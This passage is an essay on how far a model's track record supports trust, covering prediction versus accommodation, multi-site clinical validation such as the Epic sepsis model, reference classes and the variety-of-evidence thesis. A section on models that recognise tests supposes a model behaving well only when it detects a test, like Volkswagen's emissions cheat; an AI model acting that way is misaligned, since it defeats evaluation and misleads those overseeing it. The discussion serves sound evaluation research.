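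The philosopher John Worrall concludes that whether a result supports a theory depends on whether someone used the result to build the theory. If a scientist uses a measurement to set an adjustable number, the measurement supports that setting, assuming the general theory is right, but it does not support the general theory. Worrall also re-examined the French Academy's 1819 decision to give Augustin Fresnel a prize for his wave theory of light. The theory surprisingly implied that the shadow of a small disc should have a bright spot at its centre, and an experiment confirmed it. Worrall argues that the judges were at least as impressed by how well the theory explained patterns of light they already knew about.

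On Worrall's view, an old benchmark question can be as good as a new one if neither the model nor its developers have used it. New questions are useful mainly because it is easier to be sure that nobody has used them, though even a new question can be a poor test if the training data contain a close copy.

*Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (Hitchcock and Sober, 2004) gives a different reason to value prediction. In its example, a scientist named Penny builds a theory from part of the data and correctly predicts the rest, while another, Annie, builds hers from all the data. Annie may have made her theory too complicated to fit every random variation. Penny could have done the same with her part of the data, but her theory would then probably have predicted the rest badly. Penny's success is therefore evidence that she did not overfit.

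Hitchcock and Sober see no special value in prediction beyond this. If we can see that Annie balanced fit against simplicity properly, Penny's successful predictions give us no reason to prefer her theory. Annie's might be better, because she used more data.

In simple cases, the bound for fixed models can justify trusting a model's score on its training data. Suppose a developer uses 10,000 training cases to choose the best of 1,000 possible cut-offs for a blood test. The possible cut-offs were fixed before the developer saw the data, so the chosen cut-off's score on those cases is within 2.3 percentage points of its true value, with 95% confidence. Sterkenburg explains that similar guarantees hold for infinite sets of models if the set is not too flexible. The standard measure of flexibility is the largest number of cases that the models in the set can label in every possible way. But he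 notes that this theory seems unable to explain why large neural networks do well on new data.

Someone judging a large language model is usually in the position where Hitchcock and Sober think prediction matters most, because they can't see whether the model memorised its answers, and the developer may not have disclosed how many versions it tried. Full disclosure would help only with the second problem. A developer could deal with both by freezing and publishing the model before anyone writes the questions, although the score would still apply only to the kind of questions on the test.

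## When more settings are worth more than more cases

Suppose the scan program is right on 90% of 100,000 scans at one hospital, which is enough scans to estimate its accuracy there to within a fraction of a percentage point. Another hospital may have older scanners, sicker patients or different rules about who gets a scan, and the program might be right only 80% of the time there. Testing it on 100,000 more scans from the first hospital would barely narrow the range of its possible accuracy at the second.

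The value of adding settings rather than cases depends on how much the model's performance varies between settings. A setting can be a place, a period, a group of patients or a type of equipment.

### The two-level calculation

Suppose the program's true accuracy varies from one hospital to another with standard deviation τ. Within a hospital, each answer is right or wrong, which adds a variance of σ² per case. For a program that is right 90% of the time, σ² is about 0.9 × 0.1, so σ is 30 percentage points. If a tester picks k hospitals at random, checks n cases at each and averages the scores, the variance of that average is

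τ²/k + σ²/(kn).

More cases per hospital shrink only the second term, as with repeated runs of the same question. The table shows the standard error of the average when τ is 5 points.

| Hospitals | Cases at each | Total cases | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 1.1 |

This is the design effect again, with hospitals as the clusters. The correlation between two cases from the same hospital is only about 0.03, but with 100,000 cases per cluster, it reduces the effective sample size to 36. A tester would learn as much about the average hospital from one scan at each of 36 hospitals.

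Adding a hospital usually costs more than adding a scan. For a fixed budget, the most precise average comes from checking (σ/τ) × √r cases at each hospital, where r is the cost of adding a hospital divided by the cost of checking a case. With σ/τ = 6, the best number is 60 scans per hospital if a new hospital costs as much as 100 scans, and only 600 if it costs as much as 10,000.

### Predicting the next hospital

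A hospital considering buying the program needs to know how accurate it will be there. That accuracy typically differs from the average by about τ, so the variance of the prediction is τ² plus the variance of the estimated average. With 100 cases at each of ten hospitals, the standard error of the prediction is 5.3 points, compared with 1.8 for the average. If the tester knows τ, the 95% interval for the average runs from about 86% to 94%, and the interval for a new hospital, called a prediction interval, runs from about 80% to 100%. Testing at 1,000 hospitals would make the interval for the average very narrow but would hardly change the prediction interval, because accuracy would still vary between hospitals.

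The tester rarely knows τ and can't estimate it from a single hospital. A score of 90% at one site is equally compatible with a program that scores 90% everywhere and one whose accuracy varies widely. Two or three sites are not much better. If the true accuracies at three hospitals have a standard deviation of 5 points, the 95% interval for τ runs from 2.6 to 31 points. With ten hospitals, it runs from 3.4 to 9.1. Allowing for this uncertainty widens the prediction based on ten hospitals from about 10 points either side of the average to about 12.

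Medical studies usually measure a model by its AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a model for predicting which Covid-19 patients would die in hospital. Researchers tested it on 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. Its average AUROC was 0.77, but the prediction interval for a new group ran from 0.63 to 0.87. The accuracy of its risk estimates varied even more. On average there were 0.65 deaths for every death the model predicted, and the prediction interval ran from 0.23 to 1.89. A new hospital could therefore find that the model predicted more than four times as many deaths as occurred, or only about half as many.

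Sometimes a buyer only wants to know whether the program will meet a minimum standard, such as 85% accuracy. Each hospital is then a single trial, and the zero-failure bound applies to hospitals. If the program meets the standard at ten hospitals out of ten, the 95% ceiling on the share of hospitals where it would fall short is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%. Lowering that ceiling to 5% would take 59 hospitals, all meeting the standard. This caution is justified because if the true accuracies follow a bell curve centred on 90% with a τ of 5 points, 16% of hospitals fall short, yet ten randomly chosen hospitals would all meet the standard 18% of the time.

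The ceiling also assumes that each hospital's test is large enough to expose a failure. With 100 scans, a model whose true accuracy at a hospital is 80% has a 13% chance of scoring 85% or more there. If every failing hospital were like that, the ceiling would rise from 26% to about 30%. The ceiling also assumes that the ten hospitals are a random sample, but those that take part in studies are often large teaching hospitals.

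### When more cases are worth more

If τ is small, the larger record gives a more precise average. The 100,000 cases at one hospital and the 1,000 spread over ten give equally precise averages when τ is about 1 point. When τ is half a point, the standard error is 0.5 points for the single hospital and 1.0 for the ten.

More cases can also be worth more when failures are rare in every setting. Suppose the program fails on between 1 and 3 scans in 10,000, depending on the hospital. A test of 1,000 scans across ten hospitals will probably show no failures, which only puts a ceiling of 0.3% on the failure rate. A test of 100,000 scans at one hospital will show roughly 10 to 30 failures, which is a fairly good guide to the rate at any of the others. But the tester needs some reason to believe the rates are this similar, and data from one hospital can't provide one. If the program fails on half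 the scans from an unfamiliar type of scanner, ten scans from one of those scanners would almost certainly reveal the problem, but 100,000 scans from a hospital without one would not.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the patient's organs begin to fail. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American maker of hospital records software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic had built and validated the model on data from 405,000 patient encounters.

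External validation tests a finished model on data from places, times or groups absent from the data used to build it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but at Michigan it was 0.63. The model raised alerts in 18% of the stays and still missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only about 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

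Some of the drop from Epic's figures must come from a change in what counted as success, rather than from the change of hospital. *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, from University of Michigan IHPI, explains that Epic had identified sepsis partly from billing records and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to the one public health agencies use, and ignored scores that came after a clinician had already acted. Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low alert threshold, suited to a team that wants to check many patients. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms and missed more sepsis, but it wouldn't have changed the AUROC.

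*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that later external validations of the model found AUROCs ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

In 2022, Epic released a second version that hospitals can tune using their own past data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters in four American health systems. They used the same definition of sepsis in all four, so the results are much easier to compare.

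| Health system | AUROC | Score that catches 60% of sepsis cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 39% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 44% |
| Emory (Atlanta) | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 72% |
| MetroHealth (Cleveland) | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 60% |

The new version did better than the old one at all four sites, where the old one's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. But the differences between sites are far too large to be due to chance. Each AUROC has a 95% interval of only about ±0.01, while the standard deviation between the four sites is about 0.05. A prediction interval for a fifth health system, calculated on a scale that keeps the AUROC below 1, runs from about 0.62 to 0.97. It is so wide mainly because τ is hard to estimate from four sites. Epic's own tests at three sites had given AUROCs of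 0.83 to 0.86. Of the four new results, two were above that range and one was below it.

Wong and colleagues suspect that sepsis is easier to predict when patients arrive with it than when they develop it in hospital, which would explain the better results at Emory and MetroHealth. But a higher AUROC didn't guarantee more useful alerts. MetroHealth had the best AUROC, but a smaller share of its flagged patients had sepsis than in Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. A threshold that suits one hospital can also be wrong for another. With Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases.

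All four systems had first tuned the model to their own patients, so these differences remained even after tuning. The study can't show how well the model would do at a hospital that skipped this step. It also left out 10% to 30% of the sepsis cases at each site, because those patients met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arriving and had no blood count yet. Epic advises against relying on the model's scores for such patients.

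### Training in one place and testing in another

In *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues (2024) tried to predict which people with schizophrenia would improve after four weeks in a drug trial. They had data on 1,513 patients from five trials, including one of teenagers and one of older adults. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the shares of improving and non-improving patients that a model identifies correctly. Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

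| How they tested the models | Average balanced accuracy | Tests significantly better than chance |
|---|---|---|
| On the patients used for training | 0.72 | 5 of 5 |
| On other patients from the same trial | 0.60 | 3 of 5 |
| On patients from a different trial | 0.54 | 3 of 20 |
| Trained on four trials, tested on the fifth | 0.54 | 2 of 5 |

Overfitting caused two thirds of the fall from 0.72 to 0.54, and that part of the fall appeared within a single trial. The models then had little predictive power left to lose when applied to another trial. Still, the usual test, on other patients from the same trial, made them look better than they were.

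The five trials recruited patients at 194 sites on four continents, but all the patients within each trial met the same entry criteria and followed the same protocol. A trial with 40 sites may therefore count as one setting if the differences that matter are between trials.

Training on more settings sometimes helps. In *Evaluating the generalisability of LiSep LSTM for early prediction of septic shock*, Tan, Froese and colleagues (2026) used intensive-care records from Boston and Amsterdam to study a neural network that predicts septic shock, the most severe form of sepsis.

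| Training data | AUROC in Boston | AUROC in Amsterdam |
|---|---|---|
| Same hospital | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Other hospital | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Both hospitals | 0.75 | 0.84 |

In Amsterdam, a model trained on about 18,000 local admissions did much better than one trained on about 40,000 from Boston. A model trained on data from both hospitals worked tolerably well in both places but was worse than the local model in each. The hospitals recorded data differently. One blood test was missing from 87% of the Amsterdam data and less than 1% of the Boston data, and Amsterdam recorded ages only in bands to protect patients' privacy.

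When Tan and colleagues tested the jointly trained model on patients from both hospitals at once, its AUROC was 0.86, higher than at either hospital alone. The combined figure probably overstates how useful the model is. Hours labelled positive for septic shock were 16 times as common in the Boston data, so a model can raise its combined AUROC just by giving Boston patients higher scores. That wouldn't help a doctor in Boston or Amsterdam choose which patient to see first. Results from several sites are therefore safer to report separately for each site.

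Some models do keep their performance in new settings. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, tested a sepsis model from Duke University in North Carolina on 205,005 visits to four emergency departments in Ohio. Its AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.96 at all four. This is good evidence that the model works outside Duke, but it's weaker than four independent successes would be. All four departments belong to one health system, many of the researchers work at Duke, and emergency departments may be where sepsis is easiest to predict.

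### Why performance changes

Van Calster and colleagues give three reasons a model's performance changes: patients differ, measurements differ, and both change over time. A difference between patients can lower a model's score even if the model works the same way. When researchers tested 104 models of heart disease risk on new data, the median AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.64. About a third of the fall occurred because the new patients were more alike and so harder to rank by risk.

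Differences in how cases are measured can reveal that a model learned the wrong thing. A neural network that detected hip fractures in x-rays had an AUROC of 0.78. When researchers compared patients with and without fractures who were similar in age, sex, weight and symptoms, the AUROC fell to 0.67. When they also matched the type of scanner and how urgently the doctor had ordered the x-ray, it fell to 0.52, barely better than guessing. The network had apparently relied on clues about how the hospital handled each patient. Those clues may keep working on new cases at the same hospital, so a larger test there would not have exposed the problem.

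A large record can also go out of date. Researchers tested EuroSCORE, a model that predicts deaths after heart surgery, against 317,292 operations performed in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, it predicted that 5.6% of patients would die, and 4.1% did. By the end, it predicted 7.6%, and only 2.8% died. Its ability to rank patients by risk hardly changed, so someone who followed only the AUROC would have missed the growing error. Using a model can also make its record obsolete. If doctors treat the patients it flags and prevent some of the deaths it predicted, its predictions will look too high.

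### Which record applies to the next case

The generality problem is closely related to the reference-class problem, which is how to choose the group whose failure rate applies to the next case. John Venn discussed it in the nineteenth century, and Hans Reichenbach later recommended using the narrowest group for which reliable statistics exist.

For the earlier scan of a child from an ageing machine, suppose the hospital's record breaks down as follows.

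| Group | Scans | Failures | Observed failure rate | 95% ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All scans | 1,000 | 10 | 1% | 1.7% |
| Ageing machines | 200 | 4 | 2% | 4.5% |
| Children | 100 | 3 | 3% | 7.6% |
| Children on ageing machines | 5 | 0 | 0% | 45% |

The narrowest group most resembles the next scan but provides almost no evidence. Reichenbach's advice rules it out, but doesn't settle whether to use the figure for children or the one for ageing machines. The failure rate is three times the overall rate for children and twice the overall rate for ageing machines, so the hospital could assume that the two risks multiply, which would give about 6%. That is a reasonable guess, but five scans are too few to test it.

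Searching through groups for a bad one can also produce false alarms. If the hospital splits 1,000 scans into 50 groups of 20, and the true failure rate is 1% in every group, there is a 57% chance that at least one group will show a failure rate of 10% or more by luck. It is better to choose the groups beforehand, on medical or technical grounds, or to check a suspicious group with new scans.

An average can also hide a group the model serves badly. Wiesbrock imagines a train that is allowed to fail to detect a person on the track about once in 100 million cases. It fails to detect people with light skin once in 10 billion cases and people with dark skin twice in 100 million. If the two groups are equally common, the average roughly meets the requirement, but the train is 200 times more likely to fail to detect a person with dark skin. Wiesbrock concludes that the requirement has to hold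 for each group separately. The zero-failure bound then applies to each group too, so testing the requirement for ten groups takes about ten times as many trials as testing it for the average.

Two models with equally good records may also disagree about the same person. *Do population-level risk prediction models that use routinely collected health data* (2019) mentions two well-known calculators of heart disease risk, Framingham and QRISK2, that varied considerably in their predictions of high risk although they were similarly accurate across the population. If one calculator gives a patient a high risk and the other a low one, the patient can't tell which is right from the calculators' overall accuracy.

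### Models that can recognise a test

The record may not apply at all if a model behaves differently when it is being tested. In 2015, American regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect the official emissions test and reduce their pollution during it. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. They passed the official tests and would have passed any number of similar tests.

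A machine-learning model might do something similar without being programmed to, if it can tell test cases from real ones. Tests and real use are then separate reference classes, and the whole record comes from tests. Suppose someone thinks there is a 5% chance that a model behaves well only when it recognises a test. Such a model would pass tests just as often as a good one, so after 100,000 clean trials their estimate should still be 5%. Testing in more settings doesn't help either if the model can recognise the test in all of them.

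If people check 300 randomly chosen cases from real use and find no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate in use is 1%, whatever happened in the tests. This works only if the model can't tell which cases someone will check and the checkers can recognise a failure.

### Stating the range of a record

"90% accurate on 1,000 scans" is much less useful than "90% accurate on 1,000 scans of adults at ten hospitals in 2025, with scores from 81% to 96% at individual hospitals". The longer version shows a children's hospital that the record doesn't cover its patients, and shows other hospitals how much the results varied. The description should also mention excluded cases, such as the patients with early sepsis in the Epic study. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* (2023), a guideline for medical researchers,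 notes that places with very different rates of a disease may also have different kinds of patients. A large difference in the rate is therefore a warning that the record may not apply in the new place.

To describe the range in more detail, Wiesbrock proposes listing the kinds of situation a system will meet, estimating how often each occurs, and dividing them until all cases in a category probably have about the same failure rate. If old tests contain the right categories in the wrong proportions, testers can reweight the results, as in importance sampling. In the earlier example, weighting the scores for cats and dogs by each animal's share of German photographs (4/7 and 3/7) gives an accuracy of 90.7% from either unbalanced test.

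Reweighting makes the estimate less precise. After reweighting, a test with 900 cats and 100 dogs relies heavily on the dogs, so its 1,000 pictures are only as informative as about 340 drawn at random. Reweighting also can't supply results for a category with no tests, or correct for a change within a category, such as a new scanner that makes every image look different.

### Borrowing strength from other sites

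A hospital with a small record of its own can combine it with records from elsewhere. In the two-level model, the best estimate of local accuracy is a weighted average of the local score and the average of the other hospitals. If that average is known precisely, the weight on the local score is

n / (n + σ²/τ²),

where n is the number of local cases. With the earlier figures, σ²/τ² is 36, so even a perfect knowledge of the average elsewhere is worth only 36 local cases. If the program gets 85 of 100 local scans right and averages 90% elsewhere, the local score has a weight of 0.74 and the combined estimate is 86.3%. With only ten local scans, the weight would be 0.22.

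Results from a single outside hospital are worth even less. The model's accuracy there differs from its local accuracy by about 7 points (τ × √2), however many scans the hospital has checked. A local test with 18 scans estimates local accuracy just as precisely. This supports the advice of Van Calster and colleagues and of Wong and colleagues that hospitals should test a model on their own patients before relying on it.

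Insurers have used the same weighting for decades under the name credibility theory. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) applied it to Waymo's reported crashes in four cities. The weight on a city's own record ranged from 0.12 in Austin, which had the fewest miles, to 0.46 in Phoenix, which had the most. The estimate for Austin was therefore 6.1 crashes per million miles, much closer to the overall rate of 5.6 than to the city's observed rate of 10.2.

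The method treats every other site as equally relevant. A hospital would do better to give more weight to similar hospitals, but it has to know which similarities matter. Jang trained a program to measure how alike four cities are, using data on their roads, populations and past crashes, and then predicted each city's crash rate from the other three. Allowing the rate to vary between cities made the predictions much better than assuming one rate for all. Adding the measure of similarity did not clearly improve them further. In Jang's simulations, a test like this needed data from about twelve cities to have an 80% chance of showing that even a correct measure of similarity beat a simpler one.

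## Why varied evidence supports a model, and when it does not

Scientists usually trust a result more if they have obtained it in several ways than if they have repeated one experiment many times. This fits what philosophers call the variety-of-evidence thesis, which is that, other things being equal, varied evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly than evidence of one kind. The philosopher John Earman called it a truism. The statistics of multi-site testing give one reason to believe it, because a program's accuracy can vary between hospitals. But philosophers disagree about why the thesis holds in general, and some have found exceptions.

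"Other things being equal" means that each piece of evidence is equally strong on its own. Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, compare this to asking whether a varied set of investments earns more than a uniform one. The two sets can be compared fairly only if all the investments have the same rating.

### Ruling out rival explanations

Paul Horwich proposed in 1982 that varied evidence is valuable because it rules out more of the competing hypotheses. Suppose the scan program has been right on 95% of scans at its home hospital. A second hospital is considering two hypotheses, either that the program is 95% accurate everywhere or that it is 95% accurate at home and 70% accurate elsewhere. The second hospital gives odds of 5 to 4 in favor of the first hypothesis.

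Each new result multiplies these odds by the ratio of the probabilities that the two hypotheses give it. At home, both hypotheses give a correct answer a probability of 95%, so the ratio is 1, and even a million more successes there would leave the odds at 5 to 4. At the second hospital, a correct answer multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.70, or about 1.36, and a wrong one multiplies them by 0.05/0.30, or one sixth. If the program gets 19 of 20 scans right there, the odds become

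(5/4) × (0.95/0.70)^19 × (0.05/0.30) ≈ 69.

| Right out of 20 at the second hospital | Odds on "95% everywhere" |
|---|---|
| 20 | about 560 to 1 |
| 19 | 69 to 1 |
| 18 | 8.5 to 1 |
| 17 | about even |
| 14 | 1 to 520 |

One failure cancels out about six successes, so a few scans can change the result substantially. The result also depends on which rival hypothesis the hospital is considering. Suppose the rival is that the program is 95% accurate on one manufacturer's scanners and 70% accurate on all others. If the second hospital also uses that manufacturer's scanners, its results don't change the odds, even if the hospital is on another continent.

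Or suppose the rival is that the program works well at half of all other hospitals and is 70% accurate at the rest. Success at one randomly chosen hospital can then at most double the odds, however many scans the test includes, because that hospital may belong to the good half. Getting 19 of 20 scans right at each of five randomly chosen hospitals would multiply the odds by about 29.

Bovens and Hartmann object that Horwich's account stretches the ordinary meaning of "varied". A recent tick bite and a characteristic rash are better evidence of Lyme disease than vomiting and fever, because fewer other illnesses would explain them. On Horwich's account, the bite and rash are therefore more varied than the vomiting and fever, which seems an odd way to describe them, and even a single symptom could be more varied than another single symptom. The objection to the word is fair, but someone testing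 a model mainly wants evidence that separates the hypotheses.

Schupbach's *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* develops a similar account that avoids some of these oddities. On his view, a new way of getting a result adds useful variety if it can rule out an explanation that the earlier ways could not. His main example is Brownian motion. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains from one plant jiggling in water and suspected that their unusual shape was the cause. Pollen from other plants also moved, which ruled that out. Powdered minerals moved too, so the cause could not be something alive in the pollen. Later experimenters varied the liquid, the container and the lighting. Early in the twentieth century, the physicist Jean Perrin concluded that the movement had to come from within the liquid, as Einstein's molecular theory implied.

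Many of these experiments were nearly identical. Brown could change only the type of particle and still learn a lot, because the rival explanation depended on the type of particle.

Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, accepts Schupbach's account of Perrin's evidence but argues that it often fails when the evidence is agreement between models. Suppose several models of an epidemic all predict that a treatment programme will wipe out a disease. The programme's real-world success could explain that agreement only together with the claim that the models are good enough to predict such things, which is what people wanted to find out. Harris concludes that the account doesn't apply when the models make incompatible assumptions about the world. A track record avoids this difficulty because it comes from comparing the model's outputs with what happened.

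### Independent errors and severe tests

William Wimsatt, another philosopher of science, explained that varied tests are valuable because they are less likely to all be misleading. If n tests err independently and each misleads with probability p, the chance that all of them mislead is p^n.

Schupbach, in *Robustness, Diversity of Evidence, and Probabilistic Independence*, replies that useful tests often don't err independently. Brown suspended both the pollen and the minerals in water, so if something about the way he suspended them had caused the movement in one experiment, it would probably have done so in the other. The mineral experiment was still valuable because it ruled out a life force as the cause. Varied tests can therefore help even when their errors aren't independent, but in that case, as with the panels of model graders, we can't simply multiply their chances of error.

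Deborah Mayo's account of evidence suggests a third explanation. She holds that passing a test supports a claim only if the test was severe, meaning that the claim would probably have failed if it were false. If the program is 95% accurate at home but only 70% accurate at the second hospital, it has a 0.8% chance of getting 19 or more of 20 scans right at the second hospital, so a test there is a severe test of the claim that it works there. At home, it has a 74% chance of getting 19 or more right, the same as if it were 95% accurate everywhere, so the home test is not a severe test of whether it works elsewhere.

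A test's severity doesn't depend on prior odds, which is useful when people can't agree on them. But a claim may pass a severe test and still be improbable. Someone who started at 1,000 to 1 against "95% everywhere" would still put the odds at about 18 to 1 against it after 19 successes in 20.

### When repeating one test is better

Bovens and Hartmann showed in a 2002 article and a 2003 book that the variety-of-evidence thesis, which all three explanations seem to support, can fail when the sources of the evidence may be unreliable. Two positive reports from one source can then support a hypothesis more than one positive report from each of two independent sources.

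Their model can describe a hospital that asks testing laboratories about a program. The hospital gives the program a 50% chance of being good. A good program has a 90% chance of meeting a certain standard, and a bad one has a 10% chance. Each laboratory has probability r of being completely reliable. Otherwise its reports are random, and it has probability a of reporting that the program met the standard, whether or not it did. Suppose r and a are both 20%.

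| | One report | Two reports from one laboratory | One report from each of two laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the program is good | 65% | 80% | 77% |
| Chance that at least one laboratory is reliable | 38% | 76% | 67% |

All the reports in the table are positive. A second report from the same laboratory provides stronger support than one from a different laboratory because it gives the hospital more reason to trust the first laboratory. A laboratory reporting at random would report success twice only 4% of the time, while a reliable one would always repeat a correct report. Reports from two laboratories may disagree even if one laboratory is reliable, because the other may be reporting at random.

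If the program met the standard, the probability of two positive reports from one laboratory is r + (1 − r)a². If it did not, the probability is (1 − r)a². With r and a at 20%, these are 23.2% and 3.2%, a ratio of about 7.3. For two laboratories, the probabilities are (r + (1 − r)a)² and ((1 − r)a)², or 13.0% and 2.6%, a ratio of about 5.1. The higher ratio gives the stronger support. In general, one laboratory is better whenever

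2(1 − a)(1 − r) > 1.

This happens only if r and a are both below one half, meaning that the hospital starts with little trust in the laboratories and a bad laboratory rarely reports success. If a is 50% instead of 20%, two reports from one laboratory bring the chance that the program is good to 63%, while one from each of two laboratories brings it to 65%. The repeated report is then weaker evidence because a bad laboratory would often report success twice.

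### When the errors repeat too

Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, accepts the mathematics but doubts that unreliable sources usually behave like this. Suppose an economist calculates the correlation between unemployment and the length of unemployment benefits, then runs the same command on the same data again. The correlation may be poor evidence that long benefits cause unemployment, perhaps because something else causes both. But the computer will give the same answer the second time, so the repeated result is no further reason to believe that long benefits cause unemployment.

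Claveau therefore changes the model so that an unreliable source is biased rather than random. It either always reports success or always reports failure, and the hospital doesn't know which. A second report from the same laboratory now adds nothing, and two independent sources are always better than one. With the same numbers as before, the chance that the program is good stays at 65% however many positive reports one laboratory gives, but a positive report from each of two independent laboratories still raises it to 77%.

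Claveau's example from physics is OPERA, an experiment that in 2011 appeared to show neutrinos travelling faster than light. He argues that repeating the measurement with the same equipment would not have persuaded scientists, because they suspected a fault that would have affected both results. Another experiment, ICARUS, used the same neutrino beam but its own detector, so it could reveal a fault in OPERA's detector but not one in the beam. Scientists now attribute OPERA's result to faulty equipment.

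Claveau's assumption seems more realistic for most tests of models. A laboratory with a faulty answer key will repeat its mistakes, and so will a program that depends on the wrong feature of a scan. Bovens and Hartmann's assumption suits sources that guess. If a language model produces a different date each time it guesses, getting the same date twice is some evidence that it isn't guessing, though it may have learned the wrong date.

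Claveau found new exceptions when he allowed sources to be partly independent, as ICARUS and OPERA were. For some sources with less than an 18% chance of being reliable, making them more independent weakened their combined support. Landes (2020), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, shows that Claveau's measure of partial independence sometimes produces negative probabilities. In one case, it gives a probability of about −0.03% that one source is reliable and the other is biased towards success. Landes proposes a simpler measure that changes linearly from full dependence to full independence. This removes Claveau's exceptions but not those of Bovens and Hartmann.

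Osimani and Landes also changed the model so that reliable sources occasionally make mistakes. The thesis then fails in considerably fewer cases, and it holds in most of the cases they consider realistic.

Another exception holds even when unreliable sources are biased. Claveau and Grenier's *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* examines what happens when one source reports on different consequences of a hypothesis. Their numbers could describe an AI model with a 50% chance of being an expert at some task. An expert model would pass any one of a set of very hard tests 33% of the time, and a non-expert would pass 1% of the time. The grader has a 75% chance of being reliable, an 8% chance of passing everything and a 17% chance of failing everything.

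After a grader reports that the model passed one test, the chance that the model is an expert rises to 79%. If the same grader reports that it passed a different test, that chance falls to 67%. Even an expert would usually fail at least one of the two tests, so the second report makes a buyer, such as a hospital, suspect that the grader passes everything. The chance that the grader does so rises from 8% to 39% after the first report and to 67% after the second. If a separate grader with independent errors had reported the second pass, the chance that the model is an expert would have risen to 93%.

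Landes's objection to the measure of partial independence doesn't affect this example, which involves either one shared grader or two fully independent ones. Claveau and Grenier conclude that the variety-of-evidence thesis is at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb". Their example gives testers a reason to change the grader as well as the test when results look surprisingly good.

### What a replication has to change

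A replication by a new team may leave the most likely cause of error unchanged, though scientists often call such a replication independent. Claveau and Grenier compare a second experiment run by the original team with one run by a new team, where both use the same new equipment. The new team makes the evidence more independent, but the two teams could still share a false assumption, or journals could be more willing to publish one kind of result.

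Suppose the scan program scored 95% at its home hospital. A new team that reanalyses the same scans and outputs can find mistakes in the original code or arithmetic and, if it has the full data, check whether the first team left out inconvenient results. But it will get the same misleading score if the program had seen those scans in training, or if the hospital happened to pick easy ones.

Testing the program on scans of new patients from the same hospital checks whether its score came from luck or memorised scans. But it won't show whether the program relies on clues peculiar to that hospital, as the hip-fracture network apparently did.

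Testing the program at a new hospital with different scanners checks this possibility, but some doubt remains. Radiologists at both hospitals may miss the same faint tumours as the program. A developer that runs the new test itself may also have chosen a hospital where it expected the program to do well.

| Possible reason for a misleading score | New team, same data | New sample, same hospital | New hospital, new scanners |
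|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake in the analysis | Tested | Tested only if someone redoes the analysis | Tested only if someone redoes the analysis |
| Easy or memorised scans | Not tested | Tested | Tested |
| Clues peculiar to the home hospital | Not tested | Not tested | Tested |
| Errors shared by the program and its checkers | Not tested | Not tested | Tested only if the new checks work differently |

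A replication that changes many things at once is most useful when it succeeds. If the program also scores 95% at a hospital with different patients, scanners and radiologists, the original score is less likely to have depended on any of them. If it scores 80%, the hospital can't tell which change was responsible. The drop in the Epic sepsis model's score at Michigan was hard to interpret because the researchers had changed the definition of sepsis as well as the hospital. After a failure, it makes sense to change one thing at a time, as Brown did. For example, the second hospital could scan some of its patients on the first hospital's type of machine.

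The most useful replication therefore depends on what people doubt. If they suspect the developer of misreporting its results, having a new team retest the program on the original data may be more useful than having the developer test it at another hospital. If they trust the developer but suspect that the program has learned patterns specific to its home hospital, the developer's test at another hospital may be more useful.

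### Knowledge and nearby cases

Even a varied track record contains only cases that happened. Some philosophers, including Ernest Sosa, Timothy Williamson and Duncan Pritchard, think knowledge also depends on cases that could easily have happened. They hold that a person knows something only if her belief is safe, meaning that it could not easily have been false. A safe belief is true in every nearby possible situation in which the person would hold it. Someone who reads 8:14 from a stopped clock at 8:14 has a true belief, but it is not safe, because she could easily have looked a minute later and formed the same belief when it was false.

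Vandenburgh argues that people should trust a model's outputs only if they are in a position to know that the outputs are correct. He thinks reliability alone is not enough, because it can rest on mere statistics. If one company runs 80% of a city's buses, blaming it for every bus crash would be right about 80% of the time, but a court shouldn't hold it liable for a particular crash on that basis.

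The comparison seems more convincing for courts than for screening. A hospital can reasonably use a test with a known error rate to decide which patients need a closer look, even if nobody knows whether a particular result is correct. Vandenburgh's stricter standard is more appealing for a decision that nobody will check, such as an automatic refusal of treatment.

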